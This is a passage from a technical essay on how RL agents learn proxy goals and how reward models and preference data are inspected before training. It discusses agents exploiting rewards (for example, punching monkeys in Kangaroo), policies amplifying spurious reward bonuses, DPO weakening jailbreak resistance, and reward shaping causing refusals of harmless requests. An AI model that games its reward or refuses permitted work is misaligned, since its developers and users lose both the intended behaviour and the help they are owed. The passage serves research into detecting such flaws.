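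This readability can reduce performance. On a spacecraft-landing task, their tree scored −57, while an ordinary network scored 241. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, also says that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text. A tree that plays CoinRun from pixels is therefore unlikely to be a good pilot agent, unless something else turns the pixels into objects first.

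Delfosse and colleagues take that approach with their concept-based agents. One stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour, and another computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small network then learns to choose actions from these, and a decision tree imitates the network. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right when the player is more than 15 pixels from the left flag. On nine Atari games, these agents performed about as well as ordinary pixel-based agents, though some versions had human guidance.

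In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles, which exposed the agent's reliance on its opponent. The opponent's paddle may have been a more dependable signal than the ball, which flickers on the screen. Because the tree was an imitation of the agent, the team checked its rules by changing the game. They hid the opponent in one version and made it stop moving after it returned the ball in another.

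After they deleted the opponent from the list of objects, a new agent could play both normal Pong and the version with an invisible opponent, often by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to return. Since an agent can play well without seeing the opponent, a designer whose full run will learn from pixels could hide the opponent in some training games to similar effect.

Concept-based agents can reveal only proxies that fit the concepts they are given. The objects in Ms. Pac-Man don't include the maze, and Delfosse and colleagues say their method doesn't yet cover mazes or platforms. CoinRun levels consist largely of platforms and walls. Performance also depends on the supplied relations, since the tree-based agents did worse on six of the nine games without them.

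### When there is nothing suitable to vary

Some proxies have no matching setting in the simulator. The designer may be able to add one, or to alter what the agent sees, as with the hidden opponent. For the agent that follows its partner to coloured spheres, Shah and colleagues mention a proposal to train with a wider range of partners, which means writing new partner programs. If the agent's own habits created the correlation, the designer might have to break it by starting episodes from unusual positions.

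The right setting may also exist but have no effect on any frame the designer examines. With the shield-hoarding agent of Shah and colleagues, a designer might find a feature that responds to monsters and randomize the number of monsters, but the factor that mattered was episode length, which doesn't change any individual frame. The list of settings therefore has to include how long episodes last and how they start and end.

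Sometimes the problem is the reward. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys at the bottom scores more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay and punch monkeys. Moving the monkeys around would not have changed which behaviour scored more points. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance to the baby, the agents completed the level.

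A preference for moving in one direction is hard to trace to any environment setting. Suppose a CoinRun actor moves right in 85% of frames, whatever is on the screen. Obstacles would explain most of the variation in its choices, and the coin and the wall almost none, so a designer who looked only at shares of variance would find no proxy. The average action is more informative, because a strong preference that no setting changes is itself a candidate proxy. The designer can then vary the direction, for instance by mirroring half of the levels so that the coin lies on the left. Langosco and colleagues call "move right" a directional proxy, and their actor kept moving right even when it could walk through the end wall.

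### When the change damages the task

Randomizing a factor can remove information that the agent needs. According to Delfosse and colleagues, colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes ghosts the player can eat from ghosts that kill. Randomizing every colour would therefore be harmless in Pong but very harmful in Ms. Pac-Man. In the locked-door maze, an agent that can't see the door would lose its only clue if the colours were randomized. Before varying a factor, the designer should check that the agent could still succeed without it.

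Altered levels can also be impossible to complete. Langosco and colleagues put coins only in places the character could reach, and Shah and colleagues let each coin drop until it landed on something solid. Some of the test levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated had no solution, so even an agent trained only on levels of that kind could not get a perfect score. They also point out that reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. If so, adding those situations to training would teach the agent a new mistake.

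### When another proxy takes its place

Changing the levels removes the reward for some proxy goals but not others, and the designer can often work out which ones before retraining. For CoinRun, the table shows whether an agent with each proxy goal could still earn full reward in every training level, assuming that the coin is the only yellow object in the original game.

| Change to the levels | Go right | Go to the end of the level | Go to anything yellow |
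|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mirror half of them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Put the coin in random reachable places | No | No | Yes |
| Also add yellow objects that end the level without reward | No | No | No |

The yellow objects have to end the level. If they just gave no reward, an agent could visit all of them and still reach the coin after a short delay.

The second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that this concern is realistic. The yellow line was in a random place, so location could not serve as a proxy, but the agent usually followed colour instead. The researchers designed this separate experiment to make colour and shape ambiguous, and it used different objects from the cheese mazes. It therefore doesn't show an agent switching from one proxy to another after a fix, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured how often that happens.

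Inspection of the new pilot agent should therefore test for proxies that survive the change, as well as for the old one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a suitable test, in which they keep the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed, move the cheese to each of 122 positions, and map the agent's reward for each. Agents that trained with more of the separating levels, or with a stronger adversary, succeeded at more positions. Such a map can reveal a partial fix that an average score would miss, but only for the factor being varied, which here is the cheese's position. An agent that reaches the cheese in every position might still be pursuing its colour.

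## Inspecting a reward model before optimizing against it

In the games described so far, the designer wrote the reward into the game. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often train a second network, a reward model, to score answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers, each labeled with the one that a person or another AI system preferred. The developers then train the language model, here called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

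A reward model can learn shortcuts, like any other network. If people mostly chose answers that were both correct and neatly formatted, it may reward the formatting. The reward model exists before the policy starts training on it, so a developer can look for such shortcuts first.

### Learning a score from choices

Let $r(x, y)$ be the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In each training pair, somebody chose answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$. The usual training method assumes that the probability of this choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

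$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, named after the two statisticians behind this model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. If the chosen answers are always both correct and well formatted, the loss doesn't determine how much of the score should depend on correctness and how much on formatting. Similarly, CoinRun's levels didn't determine how much the agent should value reaching the coin and how much it should value reaching the wall.

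Even a weak preference affects the scores. Suppose people shown two otherwise equal answers choose the one with bold text 55% of the time. The loss is lowest when bold text adds $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2, to the score. When the reward model is used only to compare existing answers, a bonus this small can change the outcome only if their scores are otherwise within 0.2 points of each other, so it would hardly reduce the model's accuracy on test pairs.

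### How a small bonus grows

The bonus matters more once a policy trains to raise its score. Developers usually limit how far the policy can move from its starting point $\pi_0$ by charging a penalty for the difference. For a given prompt, the new policy $\pi$ should maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a multiplier $\mu$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

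$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose the reward is the answer's real quality plus a bonus $b$ for bold text. If answers with and without bold are equally good otherwise, the quality terms cancel when we compare the two kinds of answer, which leaves

$$\frac{P^*(\text{bold})}{P^*(\text{no bold})} = \frac{P_0(\text{bold})}{P_0(\text{no bold})} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

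The table applies this, with the 0.2 bonus from the example above, to a policy that initially uses bold text in 10% of its answers.

| $\beta$ | Odds of bold text multiplied by | Answers with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

People showed this preference in 55% of close calls, but it appears almost every time in the last row, even though the reward model is the same in every row.

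The policy may adopt the trait even if the trait makes answers worse. If bold text lowered an answer's real quality by 0.15, the net bonus would still be 0.05, and at $\beta = 0.05$ the odds of bold text would rise by a factor of 2.7.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. A policy that never samples an answer during training can't learn how well that answer would score.

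### Reading the features of a reward model

In an early paper on inspecting learned rewards, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied saliency maps to reward functions learned for simple games. The reward functions often relied on incidental details of the environment. The maps also tended to highlight changes in reward that made no difference to the task, and the researchers suggested that rewards might need different inspection tools than policies do.

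More recent work reads reward models built from language models through sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a few active features from a large set. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the autoencoder part of the reward model itself. They trained it on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, discarded all the later layers, and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the feature strengths:

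$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The result is called SARM. $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the end of the answer, and training on preference pairs sets the feature's weight $w_i$. The product $w_i z_i$ plays the same role as the bonus $b$ above, so a developer can see how much each feature adds to an answer's score.

A language model, GPT-4o, labelled the features based on passages that activated them. Features for offensive language and harmful advice had negative weights. Features labelled "ethical considerations" and "calculations and programming" had positive weights.

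The printed examples suggest that the two positive features might reward politeness and finished answers as well as ethics and mathematics. One of the three passages for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites further questions, and two of the three for "calculations and programming" end with a final answer in a box. Zhang and colleagues did not test this possibility, but they could have by adding a closing line or a box to existing answers and recalculating the reward.

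To test whether changing a weight had the intended effect, they multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe answers by a constant and scored the answers in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed for all other answers, including unsafe answers to the same questions.

This readability did not reduce accuracy. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark, while the best ordinary reward model in the comparison scored 72.5. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer lowered the score to 68.4.

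Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, left the reward model as it was and used an autoencoder to find problems in its training data. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs of answers concerned with safety. They then gave each feature a score:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The feature's total activity is $h_i^+$ in the chosen answers and $h_i^-$ in the rejected ones. The constant $C$, the average total activity of a feature, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If $h_i^+ = 300$, $h_i^- = 100$ and $C = 100$, the score is 0.4.

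GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating. This step removes features that separate chosen from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety, which are the ones someone looking for spurious features should keep.

A feature's label can be misleading, as with the top-ranked feature. GPT-4o described it as marking content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet the feature was more active in the chosen answers. Taken literally, the label would mean that people preferred harmful content. More likely, the feature also responds when an answer names a harm in order to object to it.

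Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank the training pairs by how strongly they favoured safety, then altered some of the pairs and retrained the reward models. The table shows the smaller model's scores on the first RewardBench, where the original model scored 92.3 for safety and 89.4 for general chat.

| Change to the training pairs | How the pairs were selected | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
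| Reverse the choice in 5% | At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Reverse the choice in 5% | By the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Reverse the choice in 5% | By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Remove 4% | At random | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| Remove 4% | By safety features | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Reversing the 5% of choices selected using the features badly damaged the model's judgement of safety but left its judgement of chat intact, so the features identified the pairs from which the model learned safety. Even reversing 0.5%, about 500 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1. The benefit of removing bad pairs is less certain, because removing them raised the score by only about 2 points, and removing different amounts of data at random changed it by almost as much.

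### Testing the preference data directly

Some training methods need no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy shows that every policy implies a reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels. It then trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. This leaves no reward model to inspect, but any spurious preference is still in the data.

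Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, therefore inspected the data. They studied Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 preference pairs, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned from Dolci's example conversations. Data2Behavior adds a dataset's average activation to the model, whereas their method looks for concepts that separate chosen from rejected answers:

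1. They ran a sparse autoencoder on every answer and grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.
2. They sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups according to the features present in either answer.
3. For each pair and cluster, they counted the features active only in the chosen answer, subtracted those active only in the rejected one, and divided by the size of the cluster.
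4. They compared the average result within each group with the average in the rest of the data.

If a cluster has 20 features, 6 of them active only in the chosen answer and 2 only in the rejected one, the result for that pair is 0.2. The second step ignores which answer was chosen, because forming groups by the chosen answer's features would guarantee the difference that the fourth step tests for. Comparing each group with the rest of the data corrects for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer and so activating more features of every kind.

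To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they divided it by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\bar{u}_{\text{in}} - \bar{u}_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{in}}^2/n_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}^2/n_{\text{out}}}}$$

The bars mark averages, $s$ is a standard deviation, and $n$ is a number of pairs. Suppose a group of 400 pairs averages 0.12, the rest average 0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.3 in both. Then $z$ is about 4.7, which would be convincing for a single test.

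With 814 clusters and 512 groups, there are about 417,000 possible tests, so some will show large effects by chance. Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and kept only effects with the same sign in both halves. An effect that isn't real would pass this check about half the time, so it helps that they also ranked the results by the smaller of the two effects.

A second version of the method groups the data by features of the prompt, which is useful when a behaviour is good in one context and bad in another. For example, a reward model should favour refusals when someone asks for help with a crime, but not when someone asks for harmless advice.

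The tests exposed several things that few developers would want to teach:

- In many pairs, the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request.
- Chosen answers to physics questions praised the person asking.
- Chosen answers on sensitive subjects included many web links, and the trained model's links were almost always made up.
- Some chosen answers were crude fan fiction that the rejected answers had declined to write.
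- Some pairs taught the model to recognize which benchmark a question came from.

The last item may have been a side effect of preferring fuller answers. In both printed examples, the rejected answer is just the name of the right dataset, while the chosen answer adds a paragraph describing it.

### Four ways to remove a concept

Removing an unwanted concept means keeping the policy from getting credit for it. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to do this:

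- Data filtering deletes the pairs, or individual words, whose preference the concept explains.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the trait to the training prompts, such as an instruction to use emoji liberally. The model can then attribute the emoji to the request, which is absent later.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the concept during training, so the model has less need to learn it.
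- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of a concept score $s$ from the reward.

Reward shaping changes the DPO loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta + \lambda (s_c - s_r)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much the policy has come to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one since the start of training. The expression in brackets is the pair's margin, and, as in gradient starvation, a larger margin gives the pair less influence on training. At the start $\Delta = 0$, so a concept term of 2 cuts the pair's influence from 0.5 to 0.12, because the concept already explains most of the preference. Changing the sign of $\lambda$ makes the model learn the concept more strongly.

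The researchers first tested the methods on traits they had planted, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. Altering about 5% of the training data was enough to teach each trait, and the methods substantially reduced these traits. Deleting individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence than for the goblin habit.

They then tried to remove five formatting habits one at a time: bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. Word filtering and reward shaping generally worked best, but targeting one habit usually reduced the others too. For example, a linear probe trained to detect bold text acted more like a general formatting detector. Single autoencoder features were more selective but removed less of the target habit, perhaps because the autoencoder had split "bold" into several narrower features.

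The safety results were stronger. The table shows the average share of harmful responses on a set of safety tests. The last two columns show DPO with one of the fixes.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 5% of pairs removed | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
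| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Ordinary DPO made all four models less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The largest model trained on a different preference dataset, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci. Removing pairs that favoured complying over refusing prevented the damage. Reward shaping went further because it also gave extra weight to pairs that favoured refusing.

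The models kept most or all of the accuracy they had gained from DPO, but reward shaping also made them refuse more harmless requests. Llama complied with 98.8% of harmless requests after ordinary DPO and 84.4% with reward shaping. Three of the four models complied with fewer harmless requests after reward shaping than before DPO. The results for the two smaller models are somewhat inflated, because Bhalla and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best.

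Steering was less reliable. On the largest model, steering activations during training on the chosen answers reduced harmful responses only from 19.7% to 17.9%. Steering on the rejected answers instead, to explain away their refusals, reduced harmful responses to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve safety.

The narrower behaviours proved much harder to remove. This table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 test prompts for each behaviour.

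| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark behind a question | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Crude fan fiction (average rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Made-up links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise in physics answers (average rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

Only the fall in made-up links was statistically significant, and it was small. The researchers achieved it by removing every pair whose chosen answer contained a link, which was 3.75% of the data.

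### Good reasoning or complete answers

Comparing good answers with bad ones can also lead researchers to mislabel features. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for these texts and looked for features that separated the two groups. They did not study a reward model's internals, but sorting by reward is similar to sorting by preference.

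On a measure of how cleanly two groups separate, where 1 is best and 0 means they overlap, the selected features scored 0.79, while all 16,384 features together scored only 0.005. The 0.79 came partly from choosing features that separated the groups and then measuring the separation on the same texts.

The team then checked whether simpler differences could explain the result. A final answer appeared in a box in 99% of the high-reward answers, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The reasoning section was finished in all of the high-reward answers, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. The typical high-reward answer was also more than twice as long.

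They measured how well such cues distinguish the groups by the probability that a randomly chosen good answer ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half. For the box alone, the percentages imply

$$0.99 \times 0.31 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.99 \times 0.69 + 0.01 \times 0.31) \approx 0.65$$

where 0.5 is chance. Length, a finished reasoning section and a box together gave 0.70, and a simple classifier based on words and short phrases gave 0.84. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no features that separated the groups clearly.

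Nagilla and colleagues conclude that features which seemed to mark good reasoning mostly marked complete answers. This is a sensible warning, but the experiment doesn't show that the features carry no information about reasoning. The 0.70 figure varied by 0.20 between parts of the data, the team ran each analysis only once, and the words in an answer can reflect good reasoning as well as format. Unfinished answers really are worse, so rewarding completeness is only partly a mistake.

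Before interpreting a reward model's feature as something complex, it makes sense to test simpler cues such as length and boxed answers. If these cues separate good answers from bad ones almost as well as the feature does, the developer can add boxes to wrong answers, remove them from right ones, and compare how much each change affects the reward.

### Did the trained models show what inspection had found?

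Bhalla and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a feature found before training appears in the trained policy. They sampled answers from the model before and after DPO and measured how much each cluster of features had changed. The test that searches the whole dataset for each concept predicted these changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning that its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation. The test that groups pairs by prompt reached 0.58. Many of its groups contained only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

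These figures measure agreement across all clusters, most of which may be harmless, and the prompts came from Dolci itself. They don't measure what share of the suspected flaws were real. Harmful compliance and all four narrower behaviours did increase after training, but the researchers had picked these as some of the most striking findings. Calculating a fair success rate would require a list of predictions fixed in advance, including dull ones.

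There is less evidence about flaws that inspection misses. Here, the inspection found that the model wrote fan fiction, but not all of the causes. After the researchers removed the fan fiction prompts they had identified, the model still wrote about as much fan fiction as after ordinary DPO. They later found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier training conversations, and suggest that other preference pairs had strengthened a habit the model already had.

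DPO is also a mild test, because the policy learns from a fixed set of answers, and comparing existing answers can't reveal a flaw that none of them triggers. A policy that trains against a reward model writes new answers and gets a score for each, so it can discover high-scoring kinds of answer that aren't in the preference data. Pan and colleagues' traffic agents found such an exploit when they stopped on the slip road.

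Zhang et al. and Shi et al. based their main results on how reward models score existing answers, so those results don't show what a policy would exploit. It is unclear whether anyone has inspected a reward model, trained a policy against it and counted the flaws that the policy exploited but they had missed. SARM would suit such an experiment because its reward is a sum over features. Researchers could record which features contributed more to the reward as training went on, and check whether they had flagged those features before training.

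### How far the comparison with a pilot agent goes

Inspecting a reward model can fail in most of the same ways as inspecting a pilot agent. For example, a reward model that no longer gives a bonus for bold text may still give one for tables, and optimization will magnify the effect of that bonus too.

The biggest difference from inspecting a pilot agent is that the developer inspects the same reward model that will train the policy. A pilot agent's proxy is useful evidence only if the full run would learn it too, whereas a bonus found in the reward model will certainly be part of the policy's training signal. Whether the policy will exploit the bonus is uncertain and depends on the strength of the penalty, whether the policy ever produces the rewarded feature, and how much that feature reduces real quality.

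Reducing a feature's weight in SARM changes the reward that the policy will receive in the full run, whereas ablating a feature in a pilot agent does not affect the full run. A suspicion about a reward model is also easier to test, because a developer can edit an answer and score it again without building a playable level or training another agent.

However, a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a good reward model. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agents still learned to run to the end of the level. If correct answers in training always share some other trait, a policy can learn to pursue that trait even when the reward model is flawless, and inspecting the reward model would not reveal the problem.
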